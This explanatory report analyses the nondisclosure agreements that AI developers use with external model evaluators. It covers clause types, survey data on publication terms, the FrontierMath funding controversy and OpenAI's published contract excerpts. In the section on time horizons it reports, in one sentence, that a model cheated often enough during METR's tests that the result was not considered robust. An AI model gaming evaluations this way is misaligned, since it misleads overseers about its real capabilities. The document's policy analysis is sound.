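# Nondisclosure agreements for external AI model evaluators: what they cover and how long they last

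## What an evaluator's nondisclosure agreement contains

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or part of one, that forbids a party from revealing or reusing information it receives. Artificial intelligence developers, the companies that build models, use NDAs with external evaluators, the outside organisations and people who test a model or review the safety evidence for it. Evaluators check, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Much of this work takes place before release, on a checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training). Evaluators therefore know things the public does not, sometimes including the fact that the model exists. The NDA determines how much of this they may disclose, and when.

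### Why developers ask for one, and who signs

A developer that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model exposes some of its most valuable property. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model among developers' worries. How much can leak depends on the type of access. An evaluator with "black-box" access sends prompts and reads the answers. An evaluator with "white-box" access can also inspect the training data, the developer's internal test results and the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. A contract lets the developer sue an evaluator who breaks it, but it is a weak defence against some of these dangers, such as an intruder who has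 stolen an evaluator's password. The paper therefore sets contractual measures alongside technical and procedural ones.

Some information is also dangerous in the wrong hands, whatever its commercial value. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people defeat them. The Forum expects assessors to "maintain confidentiality agreements" and to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it, but it does not say what the agreements should contain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires external evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An NDA that covers test results protects a developer from embarrassment as well as theft, whether or not its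 drafters intended that.

Several kinds of organization sign these agreements. OpenAI's outside testers around the time of GPT-5.5, a spring 2026 model, included the non-profits METR and SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems, are a newer kind of signatory.

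Individuals also sign NDAs, mostly through bug bounties, programmes that pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, participants must sign an NDA and may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part in it. The NDA for OpenAI's bounty on biological risks in GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Google, by contrast, lets researchers decide when to disclose but expects advance notice.

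### The clauses, in order

Commercial NDAs follow a common pattern, which is the best available guide to an evaluator's contract when that contract is unpublished. The parties can change any part of the pattern, however. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator receives a checkpoint in March and tests how well it can hack into computer networks, and the developer releases the finished model in June.

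The contract opens with a definition of confidential information, which is probably the most important line in the document for the public. A narrow definition covers only documents that the developer has marked as confidential, while a broad one covers everything the evaluator learns through its access. In the example, the checkpoint's name and the planned June date are confidential under almost any wording. The evaluator's own hacking scores are harder to classify because the evaluator produced them. A definition limited to what the developer discloses may exclude them, but one that extends to anything derived from the model includes them.

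The next clause, on permitted use, restricts what the evaluator may do even if it discloses nothing. The evaluator may run the agreed hacking tests on the checkpoint but may not train its own model on the checkpoint's answers.

Exclusions then remove some information from the definition, usually anything that is already public, that the recipient already knew, or that it develops independently. If a newspaper reports the June date in May, the date is no longer secret, provided the evaluator was not the newspaper's source. Hacking tasks that the evaluator wrote a year earlier remain its own. The exclusion for independent development is harder to rely on. Suppose the evaluator finds a dangerous weakness in March and finds it again in July while using the released model as an ordinary customer. It will struggle to prove that the July finding was independent, because it already knew where to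 look.

Another clause permits disclosure that the law compels. For example, if a parliamentary committee with the power to demand documents orders the evaluator to produce a model's hacking scores, the evaluator may comply. Typically, it must first warn the developer, where the law allows, and hand over no more than the order requires. The clause does not cover an evaluator that wants to volunteer its results because they are alarming. Whistleblower laws may protect some such reports, but the protection varies from country to country.

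The term sets how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. Under a fixed term of two years from disclosure, what the evaluator learned in March stays secret for 21 months after the model's June release. A release trigger ends a restriction when the developer releases or announces the model, so the evaluator could speak in June. A contract can use a release trigger for the model's existence and a fixed term for everything else.

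Many NDAs add a trade-secret exception, which extends the duty of confidentiality past the fixed term for as long as the information remains a trade secret. Roughly, a trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method that the evaluator saw in the developer's documents could qualify, and the duty to keep it confidential might then never expire. When the fixed term ends, the evaluator does not receive a list of which facts are still trade secrets, so it has to judge for itself and bears the legal risk if it is wrong.

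The last term covers the return or destruction of material. When the work ends, the evaluator deletes the developer's documents and perhaps also its own transcripts of the model's attempts at hacking. Deletion limits the damage from a later break-in, but if the transcripts are gone, nobody can use them to check a disputed score.

### Approval rights, non-disparagement and four questions

NDAs often come with approval or redaction rights, which are easy to confuse with the NDA itself. An NDA on its own restricts only the information it defines as confidential, so an evaluator may publish anything else without asking. An approval right lets the developer stop a publication by withholding consent, even if the text contains no secrets. A redaction right lets the developer remove particular passages but not block the rest. OpenAI describes the check before its assessors publish as a "confidentiality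 and accuracy review", so it covers more than secrecy. A developer may have such a power without using it heavily. METR published a full report on OpenAI's GPT-5 after the company's review, and wrote that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of that review.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, whether or not the criticism rests on confidential facts. Under an NDA alone, the invented evaluator could run fresh tests on the public model in July and call its safeguards poor, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid that criticism. The best-known examples concern employees. In its assessment of how Meta treats whistleblowers, the Future of Life Institute faults the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also surveyed developers about both kinds of clause in staff agreements. One company answered that it has confidentiality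 clauses that could limit some public disclosure, but has non-disparagement clauses only where it and the employee promise not to disparage each other.

Agreements between developers and evaluators differ enough that it helps to put the same four questions to each of them.

1. What does the duty cover? It may extend to the model's existence, its capabilities, its release date, the way the evaluator tested it, or what went badly during the work.
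2. Whom does it bind? The organisation signs, but its staff, its contractors and people who have since left may owe a duty of their own.
3. Is it mutual? A mutual agreement binds both parties to keep each other's information secret. Evaluators have secrets worth keeping, above all their test questions, since a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them.
4. When does it end? The candidates are a fixed term, a release trigger, or no end at all for trade secrets.

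### How little is public

The widest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades developers on their safety practices, using their published documents and their answers to a survey. It came out in July 2025, and a winter edition with survey answers from five companies followed on 2 December. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition. The 2026 edition came out in July and covers evidence up to 3 June.

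By July 2025, three companies had answered a Future of Life Institute survey. OpenAI described results from before deployment as "under NDA / require prior approval", but said evaluators could publish freely on their own independent tests of the deployed model. xAI reported no external testing before release. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, selected four publication options, including a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. It also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name, so its answer may describe what it planned to do more than what it was already doing.

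The two later editions cover more developers. The table gives the publication terms that the Future of Life Institute recorded in its late 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Developer | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pre-deployment results under NDA, with prior approval for publication; free publication of independent tests on the released model | Same terms; some findings stay internal |
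| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | Same terms |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish on record; company staff write the reports from the testers' data | Company publishes its own summary and has the final say over it |
| Meta | No mention of external testing | Names its testers; publication terms not specified |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | Nothing specified |
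| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | No external testing before release |
| DeepSeek | No mention | No public mention |
| Alibaba Cloud | No mention | No public mention |
| Mistral | Not assessed | No public mention |

Only OpenAI's entries mention an NDA with evaluating organisations, but other developers may also require one. The survey's questions on external testing cover matters such as access, publication and the logging of prompts, and none is specifically about NDAs. Anthropic's entry on evaluating organisations doesn't mention an NDA, yet the company requires one from individual bounty hunters. A right to review and redact also makes most sense if the evaluator already has some duty of secrecy, though this is an inference from the survey answers and no contract in the index confirms it.

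The record is also weak because most of it consists of developers' descriptions of their own terms, and some of these descriptions have changed. Within a year, xAI went from reporting no external testing to allowing publication after review, and then to specifying no terms. Z.ai described generous terms in 2025 but had no evaluator in 2026 to whom they could apply. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are more consistent, and METR's published report on GPT-5 is some independent evidence that OpenAI allows evaluators to publish detailed work.

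The index partly answers the first of the four questions and contains very little on the rest. OpenAI's explanation of "after the model is released" suggests that evaluators may then run new tests on the public model and publish those results, while results from before deployment remain under the NDA, although the phrase alone could be read to mean that release ends the restriction. The survey answer does not state how long the earlier results remain covered (OpenAI has published excerpts of its contract separately). On mutuality, the index includes only a related practice. Google DeepMind reports that it neither logs nor keeps evaluators' prompts and the model's answers, and OpenAI offers the same on request where it is technically feasible. This protects an evaluator's test questions, but it is not the same as a duty to keep them secret. The index has nothing on individual staff.

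The index gives no confidentiality terms for the government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI. It includes only OpenAI's remark in the 2026 edition that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, "such as some forms of government testing" by the two bodies. It is unconfirmed whether either government has published the confidentiality terms of its agreements with developers.

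## FrontierMath: a contract that hid the sponsor until a model launched

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of very hard mathematics problems used to measure and compare AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, built it with OpenAI's money, under a contract that kept OpenAI's involvement from the public until OpenAI was about to announce a new model. Most confidentiality terms that evaluators accept concern the model under test, but this one concealed who had paid for the test. Epoch AI is also an external evaluator, since it runs the benchmark on developers' models, sometimes before release, and publishes the scores. The contract is unpublished, and nearly everything known about its terms comes from Epoch AI's staff, who described them in January 2025 under heavy criticism.

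### From commission to scandal

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the fullest account from either party. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, as is usual for commissioned work. It has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI planned to withhold.

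Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The benchmark's main attraction was that the problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The leading models of the time solved less than 2% of them. Epoch had asked OpenAI beforehand for permission to disclose the company's involvement but had not received it, and the first versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI.

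On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath's problems. A new version of Epoch AI's paper appeared the same day and disclosed OpenAI's involvement in a footnote thanking the company "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI also announced the partnership publicly, but later admitted that it had not explained at that point who owned the problems or who had the solutions.

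Those facts came out in January. An Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the contributing mathematicians had not known about the link to OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied, apologising and describing the contract. Elliot Glazer, the organisation's lead mathematician, confirmed on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and had tested o3 in-house, and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% figure. By 21 January the story had reached the business press. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it used its access in training o3. Epoch AI published a full statement within days.

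### What the contract protected

Besiroglu replied that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to much of the dataset. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reproduces the reply at length. The later statement adds some things that Epoch AI was free to do. The table combines the two accounts.

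| Subject | What Epoch AI could disclose | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding | Nothing in public without OpenAI's permission | Permission came ahead of the o3 announcement |
| OpenAI's access to the data | Nothing, on Besiroglu's account | No date given; Epoch AI confirmed the access in January 2025 |
| Sponsorship by an unnamed AI company | Epoch AI could tell the contributors | No restriction |
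| Epoch AI's own test results, for any model | Everything | No restriction |
| The problems and solutions | Nothing to other parties without OpenAI's written permission | No end date given |

The restrictions in the first two rows concern a business relationship, and they kept the contract's existence secret as well as its terms. The terms in the fourth row are more generous than many evaluators get. Epoch AI could have published an embarrassing score for an OpenAI model without asking anyone's permission, provided it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the questions. A survey of developers that covered only whether evaluators may publish their results would rate this contract well.

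Besiroglu described a prohibition on disclosure, while the statement describes a need for permission, though both fit a ban that OpenAI could lift. The more awkward difference is over what Epoch AI could tell the mathematicians. Besiroglu's apology left the impression that the contract had kept Epoch AI from being open with them. According to the statement, Epoch AI could have told all of them that an AI company was the sponsor, but many never heard this. The contract can explain why they did not learn OpenAI's name, but the statement concedes that Epoch AI itself failed to tell many of them that there was an industry sponsor at all.

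The mathematicians had signed NDAs too. The Decoder, relying on the LessWrong post, reports that these covered only the problems, which had to stay secret to remain a fair test. An NDA of that scope would not have prevented a contributor who knew of the sponsor from discussing it. According to the same post, most contributors believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it. The sponsor, which they had not heard about, was entitled to a copy of the problems.

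### An end date on OpenAI's calendar

Epoch AI says it asked for permission to disclose before the November launch and received it before the o3 announcement. This suggests that the contract may have set no date or event that would end the secrecy, and only required OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI chose to give when it had a model to show. Outside accounts tend to treat the o3 announcement as the contractual end of the secrecy. The Decoder describes an agreement that ran until then, and bruce's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum refers to NDAs that had "expired" by 20 December.

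A clause that lifted the restriction when the model launched would have freed Epoch AI to disclose whether or not OpenAI agreed, although delaying the model would also have prolonged the silence. If disclosure required OpenAI's consent, OpenAI could have announced o3, advertised the score and still refused. A fixed term would have prevented OpenAI from controlling the date. The silence lasted about six weeks from the benchmark's launch, and Epoch AI had no evident way to shorten it.

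OpenAI's reason for wanting secrecy is not on record. It may have had an innocent reason, such as keeping competitors from learning about a large order for research-level mathematics problems and inferring what its next model was meant to be good at. A less innocent reason would be that a record score looks better on a test that seems independent of the company that set it. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

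Lifting confidentiality when a model launches is a poor rule for a benchmark sponsor's identity. When the secret is that a model exists, the launch removes most of the reason for hiding it, and the delay does little harm. But the sponsor's identity is most useful before the launch, while mathematicians are deciding whether to contribute and readers are deciding how much to trust the test. By the time OpenAI permitted disclosure, the problems were written and the score was about to be widely reported.

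### Who was deciding without the facts

The contributors had the most direct stake. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post from the same period, argues that some of them worried about speeding up AI development and might have declined to write test problems for a developer. One contributing mathematician commented there that an industry sponsor had been apparent "reading between the lines" from the start, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This person drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and in hindsight thought that staying was right. Even contributors who guessed the sponsor had to decide whether to take part based on a suspicion, and the rest couldn't consider it at all.

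Readers of the November paper could see that the problems were hard and that existing models failed them, but they too did not know that OpenAI, one of the companies whose models were tested, owned the problems. Other developers did not know either, and they are still at a disadvantage because Epoch AI cannot show them OpenAI's problems without OpenAI's written consent.

People who tried to interpret the 25% in the month after the announcement also lacked information. They could find the footnote, but "support" might have meant an unconditional grant, and they could not learn from it that OpenAI had run the test itself on questions whose answers it held. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and the extent of any direct or indirect training on the materials. His charge that the presentation of o3 was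 "manipulative" goes beyond the evidence, but his questions were reasonable, and in December hardly anyone outside the two organisations knew enough to ask them.

Access to the problems could have inflated the score in more than one way. A company could train its model on the answers. It could also try several training methods, test each on the benchmark and keep whichever scores best, which can inflate the score even if the model never sees an answer in training. The LessWrong post describes this second possibility without claiming that it happened. A commenter on the post doubted that good test problems gave OpenAI much that it could not have bought by hiring mathematicians itself.

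Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement to keep OpenAI from training on the problems, though the deal's secrecy terms were contractual. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later denied both kinds of use for o1 and o3, in remarks that bruce collected. He said the company downloaded the problems for its evaluations long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after picking the final checkpoint for the announcement. His denial is specific, and Glazer, who had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI then, also thought the score genuine. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. Still, both men gave their assurances after the fact, and an independent benchmark is supposed to make such assurances unnecessary.

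### Epoch AI's promises and its later releases

Epoch AI defended the partnership by saying that good problems are expensive and that industry sponsors help a benchmark gain influence. This explains why it wanted OpenAI's money but not why the funding had to be secret, and its leaders did not claim otherwise. Besiroglu wrote that they "should have negotiated harder" for the freedom to be open with contributors. The January statement promised that in future work Epoch would tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and would disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked.

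Epoch AI has largely kept its public promise on the releases examined here. The January statement disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a harder expansion, which appeared in July 2025 as Tier 4. Epoch AI's original page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the corrected edition of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, both carry a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and both refer readers to a conflict of interest statement. The notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* mentions only that OpenAI supports the project, which is close to the wording that caused the trouble in 2024.

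Epoch AI's posts about results are much more exact. When it reported on GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it disclosed that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in that tier, with solutions. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a 2026 post based on testing before release, adds that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them.

Glazer had promised a holdout set to which OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure", but the statement then revealed that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. In January 2025, the economist Paul Romer called this an illusion of a holdout in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, so could OpenAI. His description still applied to Tiers 1–3 in the GPT-5.4 post, but not to Tier 4, where Epoch AI kept back both the problems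 and the solutions for the remaining 20.

The published split also lets readers look for signs of an unfair advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it had never received. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but they cannot settle whether o3 had an unfair advantage. Outsiders could not have attempted this kind of check in December 2024.

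A newer benchmark, made up of problems that no mathematician has solved, has a different financial arrangement. The pilot, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, opens by naming its funder, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. For the full launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check a proposed answer. It also names OpenAI as the only buyer at that point, the kind of fact Epoch AI needed permission to publish under the 2024 contract.

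Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists the verifier deal and a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data among OpenAI's engagements, and repeats the commitment to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It gives the amounts of most grants and donations but not of OpenAI's payments, so readers still cannot tell how much of Epoch AI's income comes from OpenAI. The promise to contributors is harder for outsiders to verify because it depends on what Epoch AI tells each mathematician before work begins.

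## OpenAI's published contract excerpts, clause by clause

The FrontierMath contract remains unpublished, but OpenAI has released some of the language that evaluators sign before they test its models. The appendix to its post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025) contains three passages, which OpenAI calls "illustrative excerpts". OpenAI did not publish a complete contract or identify who had signed which passage, or when.

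Two of the three excerpts call the evaluator the "Supplier". The publication excerpt sets the conditions on which a Supplier may publish its work, and the confidentiality excerpt defines confidential information. The third, the Researcher excerpt, never mentions a Supplier. Its parties are a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party", and it refers to the publications of "a Researcher" and calls the secret material "Proprietary Information". Lawyers normally use one name for each party throughout a contract, so the Researcher excerpt appears to come from a different agreement. The two Supplier excerpts may come from the same contract, but OpenAI does not confirm this, and they describe confidential information in different words.

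Under the Researcher excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but the Supplier excerpts contain no such limit. Anyone who reads all three as one contract will assume the two-year limit covers some evaluators who may be bound for longer.

It is also unclear which evaluators are Suppliers. A separate OpenAI document on data protection defines a Supplier as an entity that provides or performs services for the company. A security firm on a paid contract would fit that definition. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, as payment or model credit, but some decline it. An unpaid evaluator could still be a Supplier, since the definition does not mention money.

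### What a Supplier must keep secret

The confidentiality excerpt first lists information about OpenAI's business, finances, products, programming techniques, customers, suppliers, technology and research. The duty covers anything on these subjects that OpenAI discloses to the Supplier, and anything else the Supplier gets access to during the work. OpenAI does not have to mark a document as confidential, so a remark in a meeting about another model would count.

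The excerpt then adds "Supplier Work Product" to the list of confidential information, without qualification. OpenAI published no definition, but the term would ordinarily mean whatever the evaluator produces for the job, such as scores, transcripts, reports and perhaps new test tasks. The findings are therefore confidential as soon as the evaluator produces them. The last item on the list is the agreement's own terms.

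The publication excerpt adds OpenAI's "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof" and any work product that the Supplier created or discovered by using them. A non-public model is one that OpenAI has not released to the general public, and the definition includes "versions and snapshots". A checkpoint can therefore stay non-public after OpenAI releases a later version of the same model.

Neither excerpt explicitly mentions capabilities, planned release dates or unfavourable findings. The table shows how the Supplier text applies to what an evaluator might want to disclose.

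| Subject | Does the text name it? | Words that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model's existence | In part: it names non-public models, but not the fact that they exist | "Non-Public Models"; information about products and research |
| The model's capabilities | In part: it names the model's outputs and the evaluator's work product | The same two terms |
| The planned release date | No | Information about OpenAI's business and products |
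| The evaluator's methods | In part: methods devised for the job are probably work product | "Supplier Work Product" |
| OpenAI's own test methods | No | Information about technology and research |
| Unfavourable findings | No | Work product, whatever it concludes |
| Problems during the work, such as too little time | No | Information about OpenAI and its business, on a broad reading |
| The agreement's terms | Yes | "terms and conditions of this Agreement" |

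Most of the coverage here comes from the general words, which are broad enough that an evaluator's lawyer would probably advise treating every row as covered. The case for secrecy is weakest for the row on problems during the work. An evaluator that had four days to test a model knows this from its own experience, and could argue that its working conditions are not information about OpenAI. But that argument is risky, because the evaluator learned of OpenAI's schedule only through the engagement.

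The evaluator has to work out for itself which of its methods the excerpt covers. The excerpt excludes test tasks that the Supplier can show it already had. The particular setup of prompts, tools and time limits that it built for OpenAI's checkpoint is more likely to be work product, and readers need those details to interpret a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report details such as the tools, the number of attempts and the checks for cheating, subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". A Supplier that wants to follow this advice for a pre-release test still needs OpenAI's consent to publish the details.

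The same terms apply to good and bad findings, and neither excerpt contains a non-disparagement clause. In practice, the terms restrict bad findings more, because a developer has little reason to hold back a flattering result. A Supplier must also show any criticism to OpenAI before anyone else may read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies, warns that assessors may avoid or soften damaging findings if they depend on good relations with developers for access to future models.

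The list of exclusions is shorter than usual. It covers information that becomes public through no fault of the Supplier, that the Supplier already had, or that a third party with the right to share it passes on. The law firm Knobbe Martens (2022) also lists independently developed information as a standard exclusion, but the Supplier text does not. The definition of confidential information may not cover tests that an evaluator runs on a released model entirely outside the contract, so the omission matters less there. But if the evaluator rediscovers something it first saw under contract, even good proof of independence would not exempt the finding.

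The terms also allow a Supplier to use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI, and they count the Supplier's own work product as confidential information. On a strict reading, a security company that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards while testing an OpenAI checkpoint would need OpenAI's permission to try the same technique in paid work for another developer, even if it told that developer nothing about OpenAI. The publication excerpt relaxes this restriction only for non-commercial research and education.

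### Why release does not free a Supplier to publish

Under the publication excerpt, the Supplier "retains" the right to use its work product for research and academic publication, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI would need to license the right back only if it owned the work, so in at least some of these agreements the evaluator's findings probably belong to OpenAI, much as the FrontierMath problems did.

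The Supplier has this right only if it meets three conditions. The use must be noncommercial. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's express prior written permission. The Supplier must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure.

A model's release affects only the condition on confidential information. Under the excerpt, whether a model is non-public depends on its status on the Supplier's proposed publication date, not the test date. Taken alone, this definition works like a release trigger. If an evaluator tests a model in March, OpenAI releases that version in June, and the evaluator proposes to publish a paper in July, the version is no longer a non-public model.

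The written approval condition has no such trigger. It applies to every research use of the Supplier's work product, confidential or not, so the July paper still has to go to OpenAI for approval. If the confidentiality excerpt belongs to the same contract, the results also remain confidential, because that excerpt lists all work product as confidential and does not mention the model's release. The exclusion for public information does not cover the results, since releasing a model does not make an evaluator's unpublished score public.

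OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may freely publish tests they run independently on a released model. The contract is compatible with that statement, provided that it doesn't cover such tests. An evaluator could repeat its March tests in July as an ordinary customer and publish the new scores, but it would need approval to publish a graph comparing them with the March scores.

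OpenAI's approval right is also broad. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer and does not require it to give reasons or to refuse only on reasonable grounds. Unless the rest of the contract adds such limits, OpenAI could block a publication by not replying. The right covers "any publication or disclosure", which would include a private briefing for a regulator, although whistleblower laws might protect some briefings regardless of the contract.

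Narrower terms are possible. *Position* (2026), a paper on research contracts between universities and AI companies, describes an agreement that gives the company thirty days to review each paper for proprietary information accidentally included in a figure or table. The company may ask for a delay of up to ninety days if the work contains something patentable, but it may not suppress the paper by calling the science confidential, because the contract already defines the science as publishable. Safety tests of an unreleased model involve more sensitive material than most academic collaborations, so OpenAI might reasonably want a longer review or the right to remove more, but this does not clearly justify an unlimited power to refuse publication.

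### Secrecy that lapses after two years

OpenAI published only the exceptions from the agreement behind the Researcher excerpt. They exempt certain information from "the foregoing", but OpenAI did not publish the text this refers to, which presumably contains the duty of secrecy and its scope. The evaluator needs to satisfy only one of the exceptions.

The broadest is a fixed term, which ends the duty for each piece of information two years after its disclosure. An evaluator that receives documents over several months is therefore released from the duty in stages. Fixed terms are ordinary. A Stanford University template, for example, ends the recipient's duty three years after it receives the information. The Researcher excerpt makes an exception for trade secrets, each of which stays protected "for as long as it is a trade secret".

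The two years from disclosure are easier to count for a document that OpenAI emails than for the evaluator's results. If OpenAI discloses a checkpoint in March, the checkpoint produces answers in April, and the evaluator calculates a score from them in May, the excerpt does not specify which date starts the two years for the score. March is the most natural reading, because OpenAI disclosed nothing afterwards, but a cautious evaluator would count from the last answer it received in April.

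A separate exception covers noncommercial research and academic publications. In these, the evaluator may include information that OpenAI has approved in writing and, without approval, results from the version of OpenAI's technology that is generally available to the public. The second permission is a release trigger, and Suppliers have no similar provision. A parenthetical excludes results from any version that OpenAI did not make generally available.

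That restriction affects many of the most informative tests, which use versions that ordinary customers never get. OpenAI's post describes giving evaluators models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which answer any request even if it is harmful. Some evaluators also get to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Testing a helpful-only version shows what a model could do for an attacker who had defeated its safeguards. Even if OpenAI releases the model with safeguards in place, the evaluator can't disclose the helpful-only version's score without getting approval or waiting two years.

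The remaining exceptions apply only if the evaluator can document that the information is public, that it already had the information, that a third party shared it properly, or that its own people developed it independently, without access to the secret material. A large company can meet that last condition by keeping two teams apart, but at an evaluator with a dozen staff, everyone may have seen the checkpoint. The excerpt also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. The Supplier excerpts contain no equivalent, though one may exist elsewhere in those contracts.

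The published excerpts give no end date, though a Supplier's contract may have a separate clause on duration that OpenAI did not publish. Under the published text, a Supplier's duty of confidentiality lasts until one of the exclusions applies, which may never happen for an unpublished score. A long duty would be consistent with OpenAI's practice elsewhere, since it tells members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts who probe its models, that projects are often under NDA or stay confidential "for an indefinite period".

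### A hypothetical evaluator in April 2028

A hypothetical case shows how much the two sets of terms differ. On 10 March 2026, OpenAI gives an evaluator access to a checkpoint and a document describing a training method and a planned release in June. The evaluator measures how well the checkpoint can break into computer networks. OpenAI never releases this checkpoint, but on 15 June 2026 it releases and announces a later version of the model, and the evaluator repeats its tests on that version as part of the same job. On 20 June, OpenAI explains in writing why the two sets of scores differ. The evaluator publishes nothing at the time, but on 10 April 2028 it wants to put everything into a noncommercial research paper.

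The table assumes that the published passages contain all the relevant terms, that the two Supplier excerpts belong to one contract, and that OpenAI has approved nothing.

| Material | Under the Supplier excerpts | Under the Researcher excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| The June release date | No longer confidential since the announcement | No longer confidential since the announcement |
| The training method | Still confidential, with no end date | Free since March 2028, unless it is still a trade secret |
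| Scores from the unreleased checkpoint | Still confidential; publication requires written approval | Free since March 2028 if the period began with access to the checkpoint, unless they are a trade secret |
| Scores from the released version | Publication requires written approval | Free since 15 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's explanation of 20 June 2026 | Still confidential, with no end date | Confidential until 20 June 2028, and longer if it is a trade secret |

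A careful Supplier would send the paper to OpenAI even for the release date, because the approval condition applies to the whole work. Under the Researcher excerpt, the evaluator could have published the released version's scores as soon as it had them, and by April 2028 it would be waiting only for the explanation and perhaps the training method.

A score for an abandoned checkpoint probably has little commercial value after two years, but OpenAI could still be using the same training method for its current models, so the method could remain a trade secret.

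Two years is also a long time in this field. METR often measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate was about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its standard method gave about 11 hours, though METR (2026) did not consider the figure robust because the model cheated so often. A fixed term of two years from disclosure would let historians and researchers check old claims, but an evaluator's results would rarely come out in time to inform a decision about whether to release or use the model.

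### Which party owes secrecy

The Supplier excerpts require the evaluator to hold confidential information in strict confidence and take reasonable steps to protect it, but they place no matching duty on OpenAI. Only the evaluator must keep the agreement's terms secret, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to publish some of them. Evaluators may now discuss the published wording because it became public through no fault of theirs, but an evaluator that confirmed which passages were in its own contract might still be disclosing its terms.

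The Researcher excerpt is harder to classify as mutual or one-way. Its labels, "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party", are often used in mutual agreements because either side can fill either role. Rocket Lawyer's *Share and receive sensitive information*, a stock mutual NDA, has the same labels and a similarly worded list of exceptions. But a Fit Small Business form uses the labels when only one party has secrets to protect, so they do not prove that the duty is mutual. The excerpt names OpenAI when it describes the company's technology and its power to approve a publication, and uses the role labels elsewhere. This would be a sensible way to draft a mutual agreement, but it could also result from pasting a clause about OpenAI into a standard one-way form.

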